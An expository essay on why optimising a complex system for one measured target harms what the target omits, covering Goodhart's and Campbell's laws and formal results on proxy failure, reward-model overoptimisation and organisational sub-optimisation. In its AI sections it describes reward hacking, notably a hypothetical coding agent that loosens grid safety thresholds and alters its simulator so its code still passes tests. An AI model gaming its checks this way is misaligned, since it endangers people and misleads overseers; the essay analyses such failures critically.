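# Why optimising a complex system for a single target produces unwanted side effects

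## The argument and the terms it uses

A forester who manages a wood only for timber has good reason to clear dead trunks and slow-growing trees and plant one fast-growing species in rows. The yield can rise for years. But the woodpeckers that nested in the dead trunks disappear, and so does the undergrowth where villagers gathered firewood, though nobody intended to remove either.

People who study ecosystems, economies and artificial intelligence (AI) have all used cases like this one to argue that pushing a complex system hard towards one measured target causes harm in whatever the target leaves out. The claim needs more exact terms, because any large undertaking has some unintended bad effect, which makes this loose version nearly impossible to refute.

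### The terms

Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing, from a set *M* of possible objects, an object *x* such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*. The *objective function*, *f*, gives each object a single score, so that anyone can rank the objects and choose the highest. In the wood, *M* contains all the ways in which the forester could plant and fell, and *f* is cubic metres of timber a year. The definition is demanding because *f* must compare any two members of *M*, giving each plan for the wood a single number even when the plans differ in a thousand respects.

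*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a process searches for higher-scoring outcomes. A company that compares ten thousand planting plans by computer and then replants a district applies far more of it than a forester who thins one stand each winter.

The *true goal* is everything the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone has measured it, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in its place. This definition of the true goal leaves open which people count. *Aligned with Whom?*, an article on the goals of AI systems, separates the direct alignment problem (whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals) from the social one (how it affects larger groups, including people it harms). If a forester wants only timber and gets it, there is no direct problem, but there is a social one because the villagers have lost their firewood.

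Their loss is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. It is also a *side effect*, a change in something the objective function does not score, caused by pursuing what it does score. The two overlap but are not the same. If the forester exhausts his own soil, that is a side effect but not an externality, at least until he sells the land.

A *complex system* has many parts whose interactions make the whole behave in ways that studying each part separately does not reveal. An *emergent effect* arises from those interactions, and no single part was designed to produce it. For example, no driver intends to create a traffic jam, and a mechanic could inspect every car in it without finding the cause.

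### The premises, and how much they claim

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The objective function omits something that belongs to the true goal.
2. A link runs between the omitted thing and the target: both draw on the same resource, or a change in one feeds back on the other.
3. The optimiser searches hard and widely enough to exploit that link.
4. So the pursuit of the target harms the omitted thing.

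The parts of the wood are linked by both shared resources and feedback. Land is a shared resource, since a hectare under spruce no longer carries old oak. Feedback takes longer to act. If clearing dead wood impoverishes the soil, later trees grow more slowly, and a forester who wants the same volume of timber must clear more ground, which impoverishes more soil.

The second premise, as stated, is too weak to support the conclusion, because a link can also favour the omitted thing. An owner who earns money from a wood's timber may keep the wood instead of converting it to pasture, and the woodpeckers then still have trees because of the timber target. The conclusion follows only where gains on the target harm the omitted thing, at least beyond some point. Anyone who applies the argument to a real case therefore needs to explain how the two are linked, not just point out that the target was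 narrow.

Neither complexity nor a single target appears in the premises, though readers of the usual slogan might expect both. Complexity contributes indirectly by making the links numerous and hard to see, so the harm may be an emergent effect that nobody could have predicted from the parts. The target need not be single, because an objective function that adds up ten quantities and omits an eleventh satisfies the first premise just as well as one that counts only timber.

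The strong version of the argument is that optimising a complex system for a single target always ends in harm. One clear success would refute it, and the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which had a very narrow target, is an obvious candidate. The weak version is that harm follows under stated conditions, and the premises above are a first list of them. Carissimo and Korecki claim only the weak version, writing that optimising a quantitative model of an open and complex system "can lead to undesirable outcomes". That is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify how often the harm occurs, how bad it is or what causes it.

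### Where the argument comes from

Most later statements of the argument draw on two observations from the 1970s. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on monetary policy at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Governments had begun to set targets for the quantity of money, and Goodhart warned that a pattern economists have found in past figures is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but it became *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim at it. The best-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

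Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argues that the law concerns real regularities rather than chance correlations. These regularities depend heavily on the institutions operating while the data accumulated, so they can break down when policy changes how those institutions work.

People often confuse the argument about side effects with Goodhart's law, which is about measures becoming unreliable when they are used as targets. The argument is about everything the measure leaves out, and it applies even when the measure stays reliable. In the timber wood, the forester's figures for the volume of spruce are still accurate after fifty years of maximising it.

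Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, came closer to describing the side effects. *Campbell's law* is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the social process it is meant to monitor. The law appears in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in 1974, and a journal reprinted the 1976 paper as Campbell (2011).

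His police example shows both halves. Some American departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could corrupt this indicator by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. Campbell also reports a finding by Jerome Skolnick, who studied police work in the 1960s, that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. This practice corrupted justice itself, which the clearance rate did not measure. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

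Campbell rightly calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". His most suggestive example is from Chicago, where people trusted the census but distrusted the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census. He thinks they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The count under more pressure was less reliable, as the third premise would predict, but votes and census returns also differ in many other ways.

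*Development in Progress* (2024), by The Consilience Project, a research and publishing group, is the broadest recent statement of the argument. Its thesis is that "whatever is not included in our definition and measurement of progress is often harmed" in the pursuit of progress. Its opening case is leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, stopped engines from knocking by adding a lead compound to the fuel. The additive also put a neurotoxin into the air. American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead in 1979, and the last country to ban leaded petrol did so in 2021.

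The case fits the first two premises well but the third rather badly. One chemist found the additive without a powerful search for ways to improve engine performance at the expense of children's health, and the damage grew with the number of cars. If this is the model case, the scale on which people apply a solution may matter as much as the optimisation pressure that found it.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who directs the Project and helped write the article, gave this reasoning a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation on the podcast The Great Simplification. He calls a goal narrow when it serves few people, covers a short period or relies on a handful of metrics. He imagines a world hunger agency whose budget and leadership depend on how many people it feeds. Fertiliser and pesticide raise that number but damage topsoil, pollinators and coastal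 waters, and although nobody in the example is wicked, an official who refuses to use them cannot keep the job. He adds that greater power to achieve a goal brings greater harm outside it, so industrial technology turned local damage into global damage. In The Great Simplification (2024) he extends the argument to inequality, saying that the metrics societies treat as progress, such as gross domestic product (GDP), are not necessarily good for nature, or equally good for rich and poor.

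The thesis contains the word "often", but elsewhere in the article the Project describes harms as "the norm rather than the exception" in how people now develop technology. The cases cannot support the stronger claim. Leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide and the pesticide DDT are on the list because they went wrong, so the list cannot show how often technologies go wrong. The Project accuses defenders of progress of cherry-picking their statistics, and the same complaint applies to its own list. The Project does concede that few people would give up anaesthetics or central heating.

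### Three limits of optimisation

Carissimo and Korecki instead start from the definition of optimisation and look for cases where it doesn't fit the real world.

The paper's *object limit* concerns the model. An optimiser searches a representation of the system, which may miss some of the real system's behaviour. Websites, for example, choose what to show by optimising models of what people will click on. Such models are rough compared with those in physics, which can match measurements to twelve decimal places. In studies of IQ and success in life, a correlation above 0.5 counts as strong. People optimise rough models anyway, because the mathematics is no harder to carry out on a bad model. Any useful optimisation must also end after some number of steps, *N*. Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. In such a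 system, something important may happen only after step *N*, and the plan that scored best will not have taken it into account.

The *objective limit* concerns the choice of *f*. A shopper who has no preference between apples and oranges can afford ten apples, or five of each, or one apple and nine oranges. Five of each is better than four apples and five oranges because it gives him more of one fruit and no less of the other. But this comparison doesn't rank the first three baskets, so he has to choose between them on other grounds. Choosing what to maximise is a value judgement that optimisation does not supply. Even a choice that looks sensible can mislead. If a walking robot is scored on the distance it covers, falling on its face scores higher than standing still, while bending its legs, which it must learn in order to walk, earns nothing.

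The *process limit* is that optimising a system can change it. Someone who wants the heaviest fish in an aquarium lifts each one out to weigh it. Some fish swim about in agitation, defecate or eat from stress, so their weights change during the weighing. School examinations go further by creating new options. Once universities use the SAT, the American entrance test, to sort students, those students can study the format or cheat. Families who can pay for tutoring gain an advantage, so the test now partly selects for wealth.

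The examples explain the limits but do not measure how often they constrain optimisation in practice. Some limits are also more fundamental than others. Carissimo and Korecki consider the view that everything in nature is fundamentally computation, so that a perfect model must exist in principle. Even with such a model of the wood, the forester could not work out from it how many woodpeckers a cubic metre of timber is worth.

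### Three explanations of the harm

When a system is optimised for one target and something else gets worse, there are at least three possible explanations. Writers on the subject tend not to keep them separate.

The *single-target explanation* is that the harm comes from having only one score. On this view, several separate targets would do better even if they still left things out, because the system could not sacrifice everything else to one quantity. The *incomplete-target explanation* is that the harm comes from what the target leaves out. On this view, one score that contained the whole true goal would do no harm, while a list of ten targets would still sacrifice anything it omitted. A small example from Campbell points towards this second explanation, because changing the measure moved the harm to something the new measure omitted. When an employment office rated its staff by the number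 of cases they handled, they gave quick and ineffective interviews. When it rated them by the number of people placed in work, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help.

These two explanations become the same if some values cannot be ranked against each other, because no single score could then represent the true goal accurately and any single target would be incomplete.

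The *no-target explanation* is that the system would produce the harm although nobody had chosen an objective for it. Schmachtenberger describes how competition could do this. A firm that paid the full cost of replacing what it extracts and cleaning up what it emits would price itself out of the market, so no firm can pay it unless they all do. A comment under the online essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* describes a related process. Firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of objectives, some easier to measure than others. Those who pursue the measurable ones succeed more often and come to control a growing share of resources. The system therefore drifts towards what is measurable, although nobody chose that objective for the system as a whole.

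Schmachtenberger relies on all three explanations. His hunger agency causes harm because its target is incomplete, while his competing firms can cause harm without a common target. He also says that "optimization is actually the wrong framework" for thinking about everything that matters, which attributes the harm to the use of a single score. He may be right that all three causes operate, but they call for different remedies and lead to different predictions. If the single score is the cause, adding a second target should reduce the harm, even if the two targets still leave something out. If the omission is the cause, adding what was left out should be enough. If competition is the cause, a firm that adopts a better objective function on its own will fall behind the firms that do not, and the harm will continue.

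## What mathematics shows about optimising an incomplete goal

Mathematics can show what follows if gains on a target cause losses elsewhere, but not whether they do so in a particular forest or firm. The simplest case to study is a shared budget, in which everything people value draws on the same limited resource.

### A world with a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world, *s*, as a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. In the timber wood, the attributes might be timber, woodpeckers, firewood and soil. The true goal is the person's utility, *U*(*s*), which increases when any attribute increases and the others stay the same. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, excludes states that nobody could bring about. *C* also increases with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise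 the others. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The person cannot change the world alone and must work through a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent. The person also cannot easily write down the whole of *U*, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. The basic model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

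The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If woodpeckers were still above their floor, the robot could give up a few, use the land for timber and score higher, so it would not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable and the timber worth having.

Their main theorem concerns how bad things can get. They call optimisation *u-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit must, in the long run, bring utility down to *u* or lower. The theorem is that two statements are equivalent:

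- For every number *u*, the set of states that are feasible and have a utility of at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded).
- For every *u*, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its *J* < *L* attributes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a level *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the floor of *k* lies below *B*.

Compactness here means, loosely, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. It fails if utility is *a* + *b* and the budget is *a* + *b* ≤ 10, because a robot could then keep swapping *b* for *a* without limit, even after *b* becomes negative, and the total would not change. Diminishing returns usually make the condition hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the budget that increase uses: (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*)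 / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*). The set is compact if three things are true: as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero; *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute; and the budget used per unit of each attribute stays above some positive minimum.

The condition on the floor restricts the result more than the paper's phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" might suggest. *B* depends on *u*, so the result guarantees very low utility only if the floor is very low. A debt can grow almost without limit, but a woodpecker population can't fall below zero, which limits the loss.

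In the theorem's model, all the harm comes from the target being incomplete, rather than from its being a single target. The theorem's conclusion is the same whether *J* is 1 out of 2 or 99 out of 100, and a robot that maximised *U*, which is also a single score, would do exactly what the person wanted. Whether real people's goals fit into one score is a separate question, covered in the section on alternatives. Economists have studied a similar omission in the pay of employees who do several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

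Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. When the designers score only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes. The example fits the theorem only loosely, because the limit on the squares rules out large negative values as well as large positive ones, and so limits the loss however low the floors are.

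### Two attributes and ten units

A smaller example shows the turning point. Utility is √*a* + √*b*, *a* + *b* = 10, and the score counts only *a*. The world starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 9.

| *a* (scored) | *b* (omitted) | Utility, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The target and the true goal rise together up to (5, 5). Utility then falls, slowly at first, and returns to its starting level only at (9, 1), so the whole net loss comes from the last of the nine units. The two attributes affect each other only through the budget, so complexity does not cause the reversal.

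Someone who reviewed this policy at (3, 7) and again at (5, 5) would find improvement both times. In a second world, where utility is 3√*a* + √*b* and the scored attribute therefore matters three times as much, utility starts at 6, also rises all the way to (5, 5), keeps rising until it reaches 10 at (9, 1), and ends at 9.49. Utility rises early in both worlds, so the reviewer can't tell from early gains which world they are in. The size of the gains would help, because in the first world they shrink from 0.24 for the first unit to 0.02 for the fourth. But the reviewer would have to measure utility itself to see this, because the figures for *a* are identical in both worlds.

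### Freezing the rest, or changing the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. Every gain on the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the scored attributes as *U* does when the omitted ones stay at their present levels. In the two-attribute world this rule prevents harm but also prevents any improvement, because with *b* frozen at 9 there is no budget left to raise *a*. The rule helps only when some of the budget is unused. From (1, 4), with five units idle, the robot could raise *a* to 6 and utility from 3 to 4.45 without changing *b*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant would be hard in practice.

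The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on a scored one, and the safest order is to switch it off at once. The method therefore requires an *efficient* robot, which gives up omitted attributes only to free resources for scored ones. If the proxy then consists of the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, there is a region around the present state in which any gain on the proxy is also a gain in utility. The person can let the robot work inside that region, recalculate the sensitivities and set a new proxy. Utility keeps improving until the top *J* + 1 attributes are equally sensitive, provided the robot moves slowly enough to stay inside each region between reviews.

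At (1, 9) the sensitivity of *a* is 0.5 and that of *b* is about 0.17, so the person should score *a*. At (5, 5) both sensitivities are 0.22, and the person should stop the robot. The rule finds the best state in this case, but in general it guarantees only an improvement. Combining the two remedies can do better. If the person scores only the most and least sensitive attributes, freezes the rest and keeps revising the pair, the process converges on the best feasible state, provided that *U* is concave and *C* is convex.

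With many attributes, every proxy in that sequence is incomplete, yet the result is optimal. However, at each review someone must know how much every attribute matters. This is feasible if designers left an attribute out because it was hard to build into the score, but not if nobody had thought of it, as with many side effects that people discover too late.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Competition for a budget is only one way a proxy can diverge from a goal. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up the standard list of four ways in 2018, and both *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise it.

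- *Regressional*: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scorer is usually not the best candidate. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: hard optimisation leads outside the range in which the proxy and the goal went together. Height helps among ordinary candidates, but some of the tallest people in the world have growth disorders that make it hard to run.
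- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated without the proxy causing the goal, so raising one does nothing for the other. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, but training a system to give longer answers need not make them better.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught the answers to test items.

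The two-attribute world is an extremal case, because *a* and utility rise together over the first part of the range and move in opposite directions over the rest. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to overcome. A statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust high scores downward. Without that adjustment, how well selection works depends on the kind of noise.

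### When the measure contains error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error, whatever its cause. They model optimisation as keeping the fraction *α* with the highest *M* from a large number of candidates, then examine the effect on *G*. A smaller *α* means more optimisation pressure.

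Suppose first that goal and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of any high score then comes from the goal and half from error. Stricter selection on the measure always raises the average on the goal, which is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean for the best 10 per cent, 1.88 for the best 1 per cent and 2.80 for the best one in ten thousand.

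The correlation between measure and goal among the survivors approaches zero, though extremely slowly, because their scores lie so close together that the measure hardly distinguishes between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it benign, which is the better word because the goal itself keeps rising without limit.

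The result is different when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much less rare than in a normal distribution. In the distribution of wealth, for example, a few fortunes are thousands of times the average. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. As selection tightens, the average goal rises, then falls sharply and returns to what it would be without selection. The goal can add at most one point to a candidate's score, so once the threshold is high enough, only candidates with an enormous error can pass it. Selection then no longer favours candidates that do better on the goal.

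Near the top, the correlation turns negative. Among candidates who pass a threshold *m*, one with goal *g* exceeds it by (*m* − *g*)/(*β* − 2) on average, where *β* sets how fast the power law decays. Candidates with less of the goal needed more luck to pass, and with a power law, those who need more luck tend to exceed the threshold by more.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from cases like this. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold for every heavy tail. When the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is thicker. The measure becomes an excellent guide at the top if the goal has the thicker tail. A thicker tail in the error turns the correlation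 negative, but in their example, which uses a very accurate measure, this happens only when the selector keeps roughly one candidate in four million.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever tighter selection | Proved or shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Goal keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Goal rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
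| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Goal rises, then falls back to the unselected average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, tends to be larger where the goal is lower | Goal falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Heavy-tailed, with the thickest tail where the goal is worst | Goal falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Selection can leave the average goal lower than a random draw would only if the error depends on the goal, as it does in the last two rows. When the two are independent, stronger selection can lose what milder selection gained, but it cannot do worse than a random draw, because a candidate with more of the goal needs a smaller error to reach any given threshold. In the last row, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking averages and variances would not reveal the dependence.

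Dependence between the goal and the error is not enough to cause harm, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the two are normally distributed and correlated, the goal still rises without limit as the measure rises, as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, their formula implies that the goal falls as the measure rises. But in that case the measure and the goal are negatively correlated even before selection, and a simple check should lead people to drop the measure.

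El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case where a feedback loop makes the measure diverge from the goal. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Yet the candidate that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539. They do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the candidate with the highest measured score can give a very poor result even when the measure correlates well with the goal across all candidates.

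### Is the harmful case the normal one?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, turn these results into a general condition. Optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and the harm may have no limit. Maier and colleagues note that the proofs cover particular families of distributions and only suggest that relative tail thickness is the main factor. The condition needs even more caution when the error depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the result depended on how the error varied with the goal, and a lighter tail made the goal fall faster.

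Maier and colleagues then argue that the harmful regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated and depend on context, so the error can grow in many directions that the training objective does not restrain. They therefore think the error is unlikely to have the thinner tail. This is a rather weak argument, not a theorem. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the goal, but this uncertainty gives no reason to think the tail is heavy.

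Their remedy, a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems, has the same problem. If nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers can't tell whether a proposed limit comes before or after it, although a lower limit is more likely to be safe.

There is a little direct evidence. Developers often train a chatbot to maximise a learned reward while penalising it for straying too far from the model they started with. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that relaxing the penalty can make the optimal system arbitrarily useful if the reward's error is light-tailed, but that if the error is heavy-tailed, some systems earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error. This is evidence against the harmful default for reward models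 of that period, though they warn that later sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. A later section covers experiments that train systems against such reward models.

### How much a proxy would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy would need before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. An example is rewarding an agent for curing cancer, as opposed to training it to imitate what people do.

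In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, which the agent does not know. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance, without knowing which outcomes will be possible. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing acting blindly with competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper considers settings where the first kind of outcome is much better than the second, and it calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Because the threshold can be as high as the level of the robot on the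 floor, the term can include fairly mild failures.

Their first theorem is that a safe proxy must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the true reward. *D* measures the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward, with an allowance for variation. Formally, *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The divisor *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

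Dividing by *p* makes sense because the designer writes the proxy before knowing which outcomes are possible. If the proxy's top-ranked outcome is out of reach, the agent tries for the next, and then the next, so roughly the top 1/*p* outcomes need to be safe.

The minimum size of the proxy depends on the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 and maximising an unrelated reward would achieve 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If, in addition, no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs.

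Marklund and colleagues use an example on a very different scale, a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An outcome here is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one safe history might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such histories. No designer could supply that much information, but this conclusion depends as much on the unmeasured estimates as on the theorem.

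The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that knows one history is good can't infer anything about an almost identical one. A second version relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. According to the paper, this hardly lowers the requirement, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances.

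That conclusion seems too quick, because some groups are easy to reach. A robot, for example, can nearly always lie still. If "nothing much has changed" is one of the groups, *p* is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to *D*, or about two bits with the numbers above. The bound then gives no reason to think that a *safe* objective takes many bits to specify, although one that is both safe and useful may well do so.

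The result about weaker agents is more encouraging. A penalty keeps the agent close to the best blind policies, and a number *λ* sets how much weight the proxy has against that penalty. The agent acts almost blindly when *λ* is near zero and pursues the proxy harder as *λ* rises. There is some proxy and some *λ* above zero for which the agent does better than acting blindly, however few bits the designer can convey. The only condition is that the best blind policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This result is called *Goldilocks' Law* because the pressure must be neither too low nor too high. In the two-attribute world, every stopping point between *a* = 1 and *a* = 9 is better than the start.

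Goldilocks' Law establishes that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a designer's own proxy is suitable. It also doesn't provide a way to find the right *λ* or guarantee a minimum gain. Marklund and colleagues add that all their results concern a proxy fixed at the start. An agent that keeps learning what people want should be able to do better, much as revising the target helped the efficient robot.

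### Where the assumptions give way

The budget model assumes that every valued thing draws on the same resource, but many do not. A forester who doubles the timber yield has no reason to change the village school's opening hours, because that would not produce more timber. The proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values fails for an attribute like this, because it relies on giving up some of one attribute to make room for more of another. However, more things may compete with the target as optimisation pressure increases. A forester with a handsaw leaves the next valley alone, but a company that can buy land anywhere may use the valley, and the school's playing field, to grow timber.

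Other people may also protect what the target omits, which raises the floor in the model. If a law keeps *b* at 3 or more in the two-attribute world, the robot stops at (7, 3), and utility ends at 4.38 instead of 3.16. Even a floor of 1 would prevent a net loss, which is one reason to pair narrow targets with rules. But the optimiser gains one unit of *a* for each unit it lowers the floor, so it has an incentive to weaken the protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see a similar danger for their own remedy, which works only if the robot does not interfere with people's ability to change its target.

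The model fixes the budget at ten units, but in practice the budget may grow. An owner who uses timber income to pay for drainage and fire protection may end up with a wood that supports more of everything. If pursuing *a* enlarged the total from 10 to 16, utility would return to 4 even with *b* at zero, since √16 = 4, and any *b* that survived would make the result better than the start. Villagers who relied on *b* for firewood might still disagree that the result was better. The model includes only one person, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

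The strong version of the argument fails whether "harm" means that the omitted thing always suffers or that people always end up worse off overall. The school's opening hours are a counterexample to the first claim, and the world with utility 3√*a* + √*b* is a counterexample to the second. In that world the target is incomplete, the two attributes compete for every unit and *b* falls to nothing, yet utility rises from 6 to 9.49.

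The weak version of the claim still holds, and it is now easier to test. Anyone who blames a narrow target for damage should be able to explain how the target is linked to the omitted thing, how far the omitted thing could fall, and whether the optimiser had passed the point where further gains did more harm than good. If the problem is a faulty measure, they should be able to explain how the error behaves among the very highest scores. The theorems don't show how often harm occurs. Changing one coefficient from 1 to 3 turned a net loss into a large gain, so that frequency has to be estimated from cases and experiments.

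## Why dividing a complex system into parts and rules stops working

In the previous section's models, one robot managed a whole world and maximised one score. Governments and large firms seldom work that way, because the task is too big for any one person. They use *decomposition*, dividing a problem into parts, each with its own target or rules, and solving the parts separately. This can fail because the targets are wrong for the whole system, even when everyone meets them, or because nobody wrote a rule for the situation at hand.

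### A target for each part

Operations research, the use of scientific method to choose between courses of action, developed among scientists who advised the British and American forces in the Second World War. Charles Hitch ran the economics division of RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) wrote that when operations researchers chose an objective function, the quantity to maximise, they usually took the first plausible one that came to mind. He warned that calculating with the wrong function amounts to answering the wrong question.

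Another RAND economist, Roland McKean (1953), defined *sub-optimisation* in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* as a choice among a fairly narrow list of options by anyone below the top of an organisation. No large organisation can avoid it, because no chief executive can compare every lorry and overhead crane with every other use of the money. But a department that does its best by its own target can make the whole organisation worse off. In one of McKean's examples, a sales department tries to maximise sales per dollar of selling expense. It can do so by calling on only the easiest customers, but the firm then loses other profitable orders.

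Ratios cause particular trouble because they ignore scale. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) quotes a later example of McKean's in which one bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first has the better ratio, but a country that bought it might "invite and lose a war inexpensively".

Departments also neglect costs that fall elsewhere in the firm. McKean imagines a machinery firm comparing ways to deliver parts. The delivery department may find that its own lorries are cheapest, but once it stops sending parts by rail, other departments are left with part-empty wagons and higher freight bills. The neglected cost is in effect an externality inside the firm, and McKean, following Hitch, compares it with the higher laundry bills that a factory's coal smoke causes its neighbours.

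Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, gave the example of wartime merchant ships crossing the Atlantic behind a screen of escorts. An analyst might judge a screen by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines out, and an escort commander would probably find that sensible. But the surest way to prevent penetrations is to keep all the ships in harbour. If the analyst forbids that, the best answer seems to be an extremely dense screen, which uses so many escorts that the navy can form only a few screens and may not get enough shipping across. The criterion ignored the escorts' purpose, which was to keep supplies moving. Hitch concluded that people should beware of any criterion that needs one constraint after another to prevent absurd results.

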